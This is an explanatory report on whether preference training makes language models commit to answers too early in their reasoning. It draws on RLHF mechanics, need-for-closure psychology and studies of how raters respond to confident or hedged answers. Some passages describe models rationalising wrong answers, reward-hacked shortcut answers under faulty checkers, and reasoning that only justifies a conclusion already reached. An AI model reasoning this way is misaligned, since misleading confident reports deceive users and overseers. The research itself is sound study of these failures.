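# Does preference training push language models toward premature commitment in reasoning?

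## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Preference training is one of the last stages of building a language model. Raters, who may be people or other AI systems, compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then adjust the model so that it writes more answers like the ones the raters picked. This method did much to turn programs that continue text into assistants that follow instructions. But if raters like confident answers, a model trained on their choices might settle on an answer too early in its reasoning and revise it too little afterwards.

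A question about a car wash shows the behaviour at issue. A user wants to wash a car, mentions that the car wash is 100 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the only correct answer is to drive. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025, recommended walking and then justified the advice fluently. Jo then gave the question to Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights. In one run, with a prompt that required a fixed answer format, Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about walking speed, weather and effort. It mentioned once that the car might already be near the car wash, but dropped the point and told the user to walk.

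Preference training may have taught a model to answer like this, but the example doesn't show that it did. The model could also have learned the answer from ordinary writing, which often advises people to walk short distances, and Jo traces the error to surface features of the question. We need to know what each stage of training rewards before we can attribute the error to one of them.

### How the training stages work

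A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Developers use this by having the model write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. This reasoning can shape the answer, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual next steps for reasoning models: supervised fine-tuning, then optionally preference training, then outcome reinforcement learning. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its Think variant goes through all three stages and the team released the data and intermediate models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

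In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Other models can also supply the examples. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). If those two models tend to commit to an answer early, a model that imitates them can learn to do the same before preference training begins.

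Preference training starts from comparisons. For InstructGPT the contractors ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model to the rankings: a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. In it, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

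$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring A. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. To train the reward model, developers tune it until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

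The formula has no term for truth. If the chosen answers tend to be correct and also tend to sound confident, the reward model can fit the data by scoring either trait highly, and the comparisons alone may not show which one the raters cared about.

Next comes reinforcement learning, which gives the whole procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) pushes the language model toward higher scores. Reward models are reliable only on text that resembles what they trained on, so the objective subtracts a penalty for leaving the starting model:

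$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{start}}$.

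This problem has an exact solution: multiply the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, suppose raters prefer the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4, and the starting model writes each version half the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that reached the exact solution would write the confident version about 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore, in principle, become a near-universal one in the model, though real training runs may stop well short of that point.

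Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It does this by rearranging the exact solution so that an answer's reward depends only on how much more probable the answer has become than it was in the starting model.

Some preference pairs are made without human judges. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in the Olmo 3 data whose preferred answers come from Qwen3-32B and whose rejected answers come from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For another set, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from the outputs of 23 models. Any preference for confident answers in such data would have to come from the judging model or from a difference in style between large and small models.

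Outcome reinforcement learning, often called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a checker. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, sets the reward at 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, on roughly 30,000 prompts such as school mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check. The reward doesn't depend on raters' preferences or on how the model reached its answer, so a correct answer earns 10 whether the model settled on it in the first line or worked it out by the last.

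### Four links from raters to reasoning

The hypothesis that preference training causes premature commitment is a chain of four claims:

1. Raters favour confident answers over hesitant ones of the same quality.
2. Reward models learn this taste, or DPO absorbs it straight from the comparisons.
3. Training on it makes the model's answers more confident.
4. The change reaches the reasoning, so that the model settles on its answer earlier in the chain of thought and revises it less.

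DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, asserts the first three with little hedging: raters mark down responses that admit uncertainty, reward models learn to do the same, and the trained model defaults to assertion. The paper is a philosophical argument and contains no experiment. Raters may be motivated by what psychologists call the need for closure, the desire for a definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. But Ouyang and colleagues list long hedging answers to simple questions among the simple mistakes that InstructGPT still made, so training on contractors' choices had not eliminated hedging in that model.

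The least safe assumption is that training a model to give confident answers also makes it commit early in its reasoning. Whether it does depends largely on which text the preference comparisons cover. If they cover the chain of thought, a preference for decisiveness can affect the reasoning directly, by favouring traces that go straight to a conclusion over traces that double back. This seems possible for Olmo 3 Think. Karouzos and colleagues note that its sister model, Instruct, uses preference pairs from the same pool of prompts with the thinking mode switched off, which implies that the Think pairs contain reasoning. If the comparisons cover only final answers, the reasoning can change only as a by-product, because the same network writes both. That effect could be large, small or absent, and evidence about final answers could not show which.

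In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models, which had gone through SFT and human feedback, with "distilled" models, which had only imitated a stronger model's written reasoning. The distilled models changed their initial answer more than twice as often. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that these models may have been under less pressure to write reasoning that people like because they had no RLHF, or that the difference in training data may be responsible. Their comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

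### Early, premature and overconfident

Early commitment means settling on the final answer well before the chain of thought ends, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers can detect it by forced answering, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studies the extreme case, a "pre-committed answer" that is in place before the reasoning starts.

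An early answer can be sensible. Cox and colleagues imagine a model that is given a question simple enough to answer in one step, along with a page of reasoning that contains a mistake. If the model follows the reasoning, it gets the answer wrong. Sticking with its first answer is arguably better, even though the written reasoning then contributes nothing. An early answer is a problem when it is wrong and the model goes on to argue for it.

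Premature commitment is early commitment that the evidence or the reasoning does not yet warrant. The car-wash answer qualifies because the reasoning never established how the car would get there. Published definitions are looser, and they differ. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, track the confidence trajectory, which is the model's support for its eventual answer at successive points in the chain of thought. They call confidence premature if that support is high from the beginning and progressive if it rises gradually. A correct answer to an easy question can therefore count as premature. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, counts only errors as premature, and only those in which the wrong option takes the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and never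 loses it. By that test, 33.8% of the errors of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, were premature.

Neither definition measures whether an early commitment is warranted. A trajectory that is high throughout can come from a sensible early answer as well as a rash one, and a count of errors leaves out cases in which a model jumped to a conclusion that happened to be right. In this report's terms, Gai and colleagues measure early commitment, and the picture study measures early commitment to wrong answers.

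Weak revision is a related fault in which a model keeps an early answer when later reasoning or evidence should change it. The two faults often occur together, but a model may commit early and still revise its answer when it finds a contradiction, or commit late and then keep its conclusion despite new facts that contradict it.

Overconfident wording in the final answer is separate from all of these. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering, and models with preference training gave higher ratings than their SFT versions. These ratings are evidence about how models present their answers, but they don't show when a model reached its answer. A model's wording can also differ from its own probabilities. In an example of DeVilling's, a model with 60% confidence in an answer still states flatly that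 Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712.

A model can also leave a question open throughout its reasoning and then give a firm answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) cites work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which reasoning models often gave a definite answer despite expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Such a model is overconfident, but it did not commit early. Conversely, a model can settle on an answer in its first line and still hedge at the end.

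### Other possible causes

A model that clearly commits too early may not have learned the habit from raters, since outcome rewards could also teach it. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems with leaked hints or a faulty checker. The resulting shortcut answers typically showed high confidence early on, and the remaining reasoning rationalised them.

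Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on imitation data could also cause premature commitment, before preference training begins. Karouzos and colleagues sampled repeated answers from each version of Olmo 3 Think and found that SFT had removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning, and DPO only a further 4%. In the Instruct variant the DPO share was 23%, so preference training can contribute more in some models. However, variety across samples is different from commitment within one chain of thought.

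Model size is another suspect, since Gai and colleagues found larger models more prone to premature confidence even before any reinforcement learning.

An early answer may only mean that the question is easy. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes, small classifiers that predict a model's coming answer from its internal activations. On MMLU, a test that leans on recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, while on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually. The effects of model size and question ease are hard to separate, because a large model may simply recall an answer that a small model has to work out. The same early answer can therefore be premature in one model and well founded in another.

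## Psychological experiments on closure and time pressure

People also settle on answers too early, and since the early 1980s psychologists have run experiments to find out when. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) sets out an influential explanation, the need for closure. Someone with this need wants an answer and doesn't much mind which one.

Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, distinguishes the desire for closure from the desire for a particular answer. A college admissions officer who looks up an applicant's test score only wants to know the number, while the applicant's mother wants it to be high. Similarly, raters of AI answers could reward any confident answer, or they could reward answers that match their own opinions. The hypothesis here concerns only the preference for any confident answer.

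### Seizing and freezing

In Kruglanski and Webster's theory, the need for closure works through two tendencies. Urgency is the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible, which leads people to "seize" on the first information they get. Permanence is the inclination to keep an answer for as long as possible, which leads people to "freeze" on it and neglect later evidence. Seizing gives way to freezing at the point of crystallisation, when a tentative guess becomes a firm belief. In a chain of thought, seizing would appear as early commitment and freezing as weak revision.

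The need for closure grows when an answer is useful or further thinking is unpleasant. Kruglanski's examples include deadlines, noise, fatigue, alcohol, dull tasks and the company of people who admire strong opinions. The need shrinks when people enjoy the task, when they have to account for their judgement, or when any conclusion would cause trouble, such as when two friends quarrel and a third would have to take sides. It also shrinks when people fear making a serious mistake, which Kruglanski calls the fear of invalidity. But people who are afraid of being wrong may accept an answer sooner if it comes from an authority they trust.

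People don't seem to notice any of this. In Kruglanski's account, someone who stops early and someone who deliberates at length can both feel they have considered about the right amount of information.

### Experiments on hurried judgement

Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, tested how strongly first impressions shape people's judgements of others. In a primacy effect, early information counts for more than equally relevant later information, so someone who hears a person's good points before the bad ones forms a better impression than someone who hears them in the reverse order. One of the paper's three experiments varied the time pressure on participants and the harm that a wrong judgement could do to the person they were judging. The primacy effect was stronger when participants were in a hurry and weaker when a mistake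 could do harm.

Time pressure could have produced this result by leaving people too little time for the later information, but the other two experiments did not rely on time pressure. Freund and colleagues asked some participants for a single overall judgement and others for judgements on several dimensions. Asking for a single judgement also strengthened the primacy effect.

*The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983) reports three experiments on first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and numerical anchoring, with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers as participants. In the experiment on anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a final estimate, participants compared the chances of simple and compound events. People tend to start from the probability of a single event and adjust it too little. For example, seven independent steps with a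 90% success rate each will all succeed only 48% of the time ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$), but someone who starts from 90% will probably guess too high. The same habit makes people guess too low when they estimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events occurs. Time pressure made both errors larger, and telling participants that they would have to account for their answers made both smaller.

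These experiments don't separate seizing (grabbing an early answer) from freezing (refusing to give one up), since both can lead to the same judgement. Kruglanski, Webster and Klem separated the two in 1993. Participants read about a lawsuit between an airline and a lumber company, wrote down a preliminary verdict, and then discussed the case with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters and took the opposite side. Half of the participants had read a legal analysis that favoured one party, so they began with a firm opinion. For some participants, the experimenters ran a noisy computer printer throughout to raise their need for closure.

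Printer noise had opposite effects on two groups of participants who discussed a verdict with a partner. Those who had not read a legal analysis moved further toward their partner's verdict and argued for less time, as if they were glad to accept any answer. Those who had read the analysis became harder to persuade. Noise can also interfere with thinking, which could have explained these results, but the researchers found the same pattern without the printer when they compared people with high and low scores on a need-for-closure questionnaire.

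A strong need for closure can also make people more confident while they consider fewer possibilities. In an experiment by Mayseless and Kruglanski (1987), participants saw photographs of parts of everyday objects, such as a comb, taken from unusual angles and listed what each object might be. Participants told that clear-cut opinions go with intelligence listed fewer possibilities than a neutral group, while those told that correct recognition goes with intelligence listed more. Kruglanski reports that, across several studies, people with a heightened need for closure were surer of their judgements. He attributes this to their having thought of fewer alternatives that could make them doubt. A rater who takes a person's confidence as a sign of careful thought could therefore reward less careful thought.

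Vermeir, Van Kenhove and Hendrickx (2002) tried to locate the moment of crystallisation. Participants in a simulated shop repeatedly chose a brand of detergent or margarine. The researchers defined the crystallisation point as the point where a participant began to apply one rule, such as the lowest price, to every remaining choice. People with a high need for closure were more likely to reach this point, and they looked up more information before it than after. People with a low need showed no such difference. A similar definition for a chain of thought would be the point after which the model's answer no longer changes.

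### Motivation or ability

These studies use a questionnaire called the Need for Closure Scale, which Webster and Kruglanski introduced in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994). It covers five traits, which Webster and Kruglanski treated as signs of a single need: preference for order, preference for predictability, discomfort with ambiguity, closed-mindedness and decisiveness.

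Neuberg, Judice and West disputed this in 1997. *The need for closure concept disclosed* (Roets, 2007) recounts the argument. Neuberg and colleagues found that decisiveness was distinct from the other four traits, and they proposed that it reflects seizing while the others reflect freezing. Kruglanski and colleagues called this pure speculation. Later studies with American, European and South Korean samples found both one-factor and two-factor models viable. But decisiveness repeatedly correlated negatively with the other traits, which is a problem for a scale that adds all five together.

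Roets suspected that the problem lay in the wording of the decisiveness items. One item was about whether people usually see the best solution to a problem very quickly, which is a matter of ability. People can decide quickly because they are good at it, even if uncertainty doesn't bother them. Roets therefore wrote new items about the need to decide. A language model's early answers may likewise reflect ability rather than premature commitment.

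Time pressure is also ambiguous, because it may make people want to finish or leave them less able to think. In *Determinants of task performance and invested effort*, Roets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2008) found that time pressure and noise reduced both people's effort and their performance. People who scored high on the questionnaire did not show both reductions. The researchers concluded that time pressure and noise probably use up mental resources as well as changing what people want.

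This weakens the experiments that used only time pressure, but loss of capacity can't easily explain a study that Webster published in 1993. Participants heard a speech against student exchange programmes and estimated the speaker's real attitude. In some conditions they learned that the speaker had little choice about what to say. Some participants expected to watch a comedy video next, and others expected a lecture on multivariate statistics. Those expecting the comedy were more inclined to assume that the speaker believed what the speech said. Expecting a comedy gives people a reason to finish the judgement quickly without making it harder.

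A need for closure can even help with simple tasks. Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014), in *Two routes to closure*, used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may name a different colour. They raised the need for closure either with a time limit or by telling participants that intelligent people respond quickly. Conflicting words slowed these participants by 123 milliseconds, compared with 166 milliseconds for participants with a low induced need, and accuracy did not fall. The evidence is fairly thin, since the sample was 98 people and the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two methods. If the result holds, people who want closure are better at ignoring distracting information, which would do harm when that information is evidence that should change their minds.

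Kossowska and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment in which people reasoned about social relations. When the experimenters imposed a time limit and the crucial information came late, participants tended to stop reasoning too soon and made more errors. When the experimenters only stressed the value of quick reasoning, participants relied more on information that fit their existing beliefs, and the timing of the crucial information mattered less. So a deadline and a wish for a quick answer may cause different mistakes.

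### Hurrying a language model

With language models, researchers can separate the two effects more cleanly. They can urge speed in the prompt without limiting the length of the response, or set a token limit that reduces the room for reasoning regardless of the prompt.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, gave six open models 2,017 questions on common sense, school mathematics and graduate-level science (from GPQA-Diamond). Half of the runs included a plea such as "I'm in a big hurry right now". With the plea, answers were on average 10.6% shorter on the common-sense questions, 8.4% shorter on the mathematics and 5.5% shorter on the science. Accuracy barely changed on the two easier sets. On the science questions, it rose by 2.9 to 4.2 percentage points in three models and by less than half a point in the other three.

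Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency may lead models to reason more efficiently, with fewer unnecessary steps. But the model that gained most, a version of Llama-70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, shortened its answers to the science questions by only 0.8%, so brevity can't explain much of its gain. GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, so a gain of 4.2 points is about eight questions. It is safer to conclude that asking these models to hurry did no visible harm. The experiment didn't measure when they settled on their answers, and length is not a substitute for that measurement, because a model can reach its conclusion in the last line of a shorter chain of thought.

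Token limits hurt performance much more. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, tested 30 open models on mathematics problems. Shortly before the limit, they inserted the words "Time's Up!" and made the model answer within 25 tokens, a form of forced answering. They also compared prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked the model to give a quick answer first, then check and revise it. The table shows the percentage of grade-school problems (GSM8K) that each of three models solved.

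| Model | Step by step, limit of 4,096 tokens | Step by step, 50 tokens | Answer first, 50 tokens | Step by step, 150 tokens | Answer first, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.9 | 36.2 | 57.6 | 56.3 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.9 | 23.2 | 51.7 | 67.9 | 82.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.5 | 36.2 | 40.3 | 45.7 | 60.9 |

With a 50-token limit, 27 of the 30 models did better when they answered first than when they reasoned step by step, though some only slightly. Committing early is sensible when the reasoning may end at any moment, provided the model then checks its answer.

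The figures also suggest that models don't always have their final answer from the start. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 95.9% of the problems with ample room to reason, but only 36.2% when it had to answer after about 25 tokens of step-by-step reasoning. So on roughly 60% of the problems, its early answer was wrong and its eventual answer was right. The two figures come from separate runs with slightly different prompts, but that small difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

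Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, compared models directly with hurried people, using human data from a 2023 experiment on rules whose wording and purpose can conflict. For example, if a rule forbids shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean, brand-new shoes break the wording but not the purpose, and dirty bare feet do the reverse. The experimenters made some participants answer within 4 seconds and made others wait 15 seconds. On a scale from 0 (nobody thinks the rule was broken) to 1 (everybody does), a breach of the wording raised judgements by 0.48 under time pressure and by 0.66 after a delay. A breach of the purpose raised them by 0.39 under pressure and by 0.24 after a delay. Hurried people therefore gave more weight to the purpose than people who had to wait. One explanation is that people have an immediate moral reaction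 and need time to suppress it.

Nunes and colleagues told the models that they had 4 seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15. The models replied with a bare rating in both cases, so the instruction gave them no extra room to reason. The results differed from model to model:

- GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B showed no detectable effect.
- Claude 3 Opus gave more weight to the wording after the "delay", as people did. But it also judged breaches of purpose alone more harshly after the delay (24% against 18%), which is the opposite of the human pattern.
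- Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same directions as people.
- Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini gave more weight to purpose after the delay, again the reverse of what people did.

For the newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini), Nunes and colleagues also varied the system prompt and the numbering of the answers. The effects of the time instruction often disappeared under these changes, while the effects of wording and purpose remained.

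In a further experiment, Nunes and colleagues varied the actual reasoning effort of five models from low to high. The judgements of GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not change detectably. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of the wording fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, whereas people gave the wording more weight when they had longer to think.

### What carries over to models

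None of these studies shows that a language model has a need for closure. In people, the need involves an aversion to uncertainty, and researchers can raise it with noise or boredom and compare the effect with questionnaire scores. Wang, Sun, Nunes and their colleagues measured nothing comparable. A model that writes less for a user in a hurry may just be doing what the user asked. Even when a model's response matches the human pattern, the model may have learned from published text how hurried people behave. Nunes and colleagues raise this possibility for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

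These experiments also don't compare the same model before and after preference training, so they can't show whether raters' choices made any difference.

The theory makes two separate predictions. If preference training produces something like urgency, a model should settle on an answer earlier after that training than before it, given the same questions and evidence. If it produces something like permanence, the model should be less willing to change an answer when later evidence contradicts it. The two predictions need separate tests because, in the mock-jury experiment, people who wanted closure were easy to persuade until they had a firm opinion and stubborn afterward. Giving a model an early answer and then arguing against it tests only for permanence. A model that drops its tentative view as soon as a user suggests another could be seizing on the first answer it is offered rather than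 being flexible.

The theory applies more directly to human raters than to language models. Raters should be more drawn to answers that sound final when they are tired, bored or working under time limits, and less drawn to them when they must justify their choices.

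## Studies of whether raters prefer confident answers

If people want closure, raters should prefer confident AI answers. Researchers have tested this by measuring which answer people choose, whether they judge an answer correct, and whether they rely on it. These measures can give different results. For example, a traveller may be glad that a chatbot admits doubt about a train time but still check the timetable rather than rely on the answer. Preference training directly uses only the choices, but a rater who mistakes confidence for correctness will choose the more confident answer.

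Most of the studies compare plain, emphatic and hedged wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with answers about the capital of Mauritania. A plain answer is "It's Nouakchott", an emphatic one begins "I'm 100% certain", and a hedged one begins "I'm not sure, maybe".

### Which answer people choose

Zhou and colleagues counted emphatic and hedged wording in four collections of preference data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged answers 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than drawn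 to emphasis.

The bias is small. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected answer, so these rates imply that answers with a hedge won about 47% of their comparisons. Preference training could still amplify the bias. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.1$, a 53% preference for unhedged wording would turn an even split between hedged and unhedged answers into about 76% unhedged.

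Some of the bias may be a preference for correct answers. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore choose fewer hedged answers. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedges, so hedges are a poor guide to errors. Some of the labels may not come from people, since one of the four collections is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise".

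Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on these collections. They used it to score only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", to a question about a capital city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those gaps would mean plain beats emphatic 96% of the time and emphatic beats hedged 94% of the time, far more lopsided than the raters' actual choices. However, raters compare complete answers, not openings alone, so the scores may exaggerate the model's usual bias.

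For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models hidden instructions to write either assertively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", among other styles, and collected 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each text from 1 to 5, and another group rated its assertiveness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Good texts may simply sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings. Comparing texts written under different instructions gives better evidence. The cautious texts got the lowest quality ratings, while the assertive ones did only slightly better than texts written without a style instruction. As in Zhou's data, hedging lowered ratings more than assertive wording raised them.

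Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models when quality ratings were equal. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

Raters' tastes also depend on the subject and the setting. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identified how paired answers differ using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into a small number of recognisable features. They estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers.

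- In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the chance of winning by 14 percentage points.
- On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points.
- In PRISM, where people discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion, asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points. Refusing to express an opinion lowered it by 14.
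- In Community Alignment, making the answer depend on the user's own circumstances changed it by only 1 point.

Zhou's four collections include the HH-RLHF data, so the two results are not independent. The HH-RLHF result also groups honest uncertainty with evasion, and raters may dislike the two for different reasons. The PRISM result is harder to explain by a general preference for confidence, because its raters wanted an answer that engaged with the topic without taking a firm side.

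Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked people to rank styles of advice directly. Their 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true and could request advice, which came in one of eight styles. The favourite, called Alternative Framing, added loosely related facts rather than alternatives. For a claim about when nitrogen was discovered, for example, the added fact was that the gas does not support combustion. The style that did offer competing interpretations was among the least popular. When a claim gave Ty Cobb's birthplace as Atlanta, Georgia, this advice raised the question of whether he could have been born in the country of Georgia. One participant said this style made them "second guess and even more confused".

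The plainest style, which gave only the decisive fact, ranked in the middle, although it was among the best at helping people judge the claims. So these participants disliked having a question reopened, but they didn't prefer the most direct answer. Each claim appeared with only one style, so the rankings may partly reflect which claims people saw.

### Whether people judge it correct

A third group of crowdworkers in Hosking's experiment marked errors in the texts. The researchers checked 300 examples of each error type to estimate how many the crowdworkers had missed. The crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors overall, missing more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without a style instruction, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The cautious texts tended to be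 shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the main comparison excludes refusals.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how confidence might mislead people. The researchers showed crowdworkers texts that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers marked these irrelevant texts as less factual, though their facts were no less true, as if a bad overall impression had affected their judgement of the details. Factual errors also lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did. A rater can therefore miss an error in a confident answer, or notice it and hardly penalise it.

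*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), from a team centred on Seoul National University, reports no such bias in people. The researchers prepared plain, emphatic and hedged versions of answers to 100 factual questions. Nine people judged whether the answers were correct, three for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both the plain and the emphatic answers and 87.0% for the hedged ones. With only 300 judgements per version, the study could have missed a bias of several percentage points.

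Differences between the two experiments may explain the conflict. The Seoul participants saw a reference answer beside each answer they judged, so they only had to compare the two. Hosking and colleagues mention no reference answers for their crowdworkers, who had to find errors in whole summaries and guides. The Seoul team also added hedges to an existing answer, whereas Hosking's models wrote new texts that differed in content as well as tone.

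The most likely explanation is that confidence influences people most when they can't easily check the facts. A direct test would give reference answers to only half of the judges. If the explanation is right, the bias should be strongest in preference data on essays, advice and difficult technical questions, where raters have no simple answer to compare against. Time pressure may also strengthen the bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that rushed raters may rely on superficial features, and recommends an "unsure" option for people who would otherwise have to guess.

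### Whether people rely on it

Zhou and colleagues measured reliance by having 25 people in the United States play a trivia game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. The questions were about obscure capital cities, so players were unlikely to know the answers. Players saw only the opening of Marvin's reply and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on both plain and emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, because they assumed Marvin was sure when it gave no indication of confidence. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

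People can check a hedged answer without disliking it. In another version of the game, 25 new players got feedback over 50 rounds, and Marvin was emphatic when right and hedged when wrong. The players used the hedges well, making the right decision in 97% of rounds.

Early overconfidence from Marvin hurt players' later decisions more than early underconfidence did. When Marvin gave five emphatic wrong answers, players relied on them 73% of the time. After Marvin's wording became reliable again, players made the right decision in only 86% of rounds. When Marvin instead hedged five correct answers, players later made the right decision in 98% of rounds.

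In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review similar findings about human speakers. Confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in hedged statements declines less. Raters who never learn which answer was right can't adjust their trust in this way.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found that detailed AI responses in a neutral tone changed people's beliefs the most. In this preregistered experiment, 304 people rated their belief in a claim, read a response that was hedged, neutral or emphatic, and then rated their belief again. The responses also varied in detail. Emphatic responses changed beliefs too, but led fewer people to switch sides. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so the experiment couldn't show whether emphasis makes people accept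 errors.

Other studies suggest that hedges help only when they appear where the AI is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the turns on which an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change on correct turns. When the hedges instead followed the AI's own uncertainty, which also flagged some correct turns, acceptance did not change significantly. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking an AI's uncertainty token by token can even increase people's agreement with the AI.

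### Preferences about reasoning

None of these studies asked raters to judge when a chain of thought should commit to an answer. Raters judged openings, short answers or finished texts. Their views on hedging may not apply to when a model should commit, since a model can commit early and still hedge.

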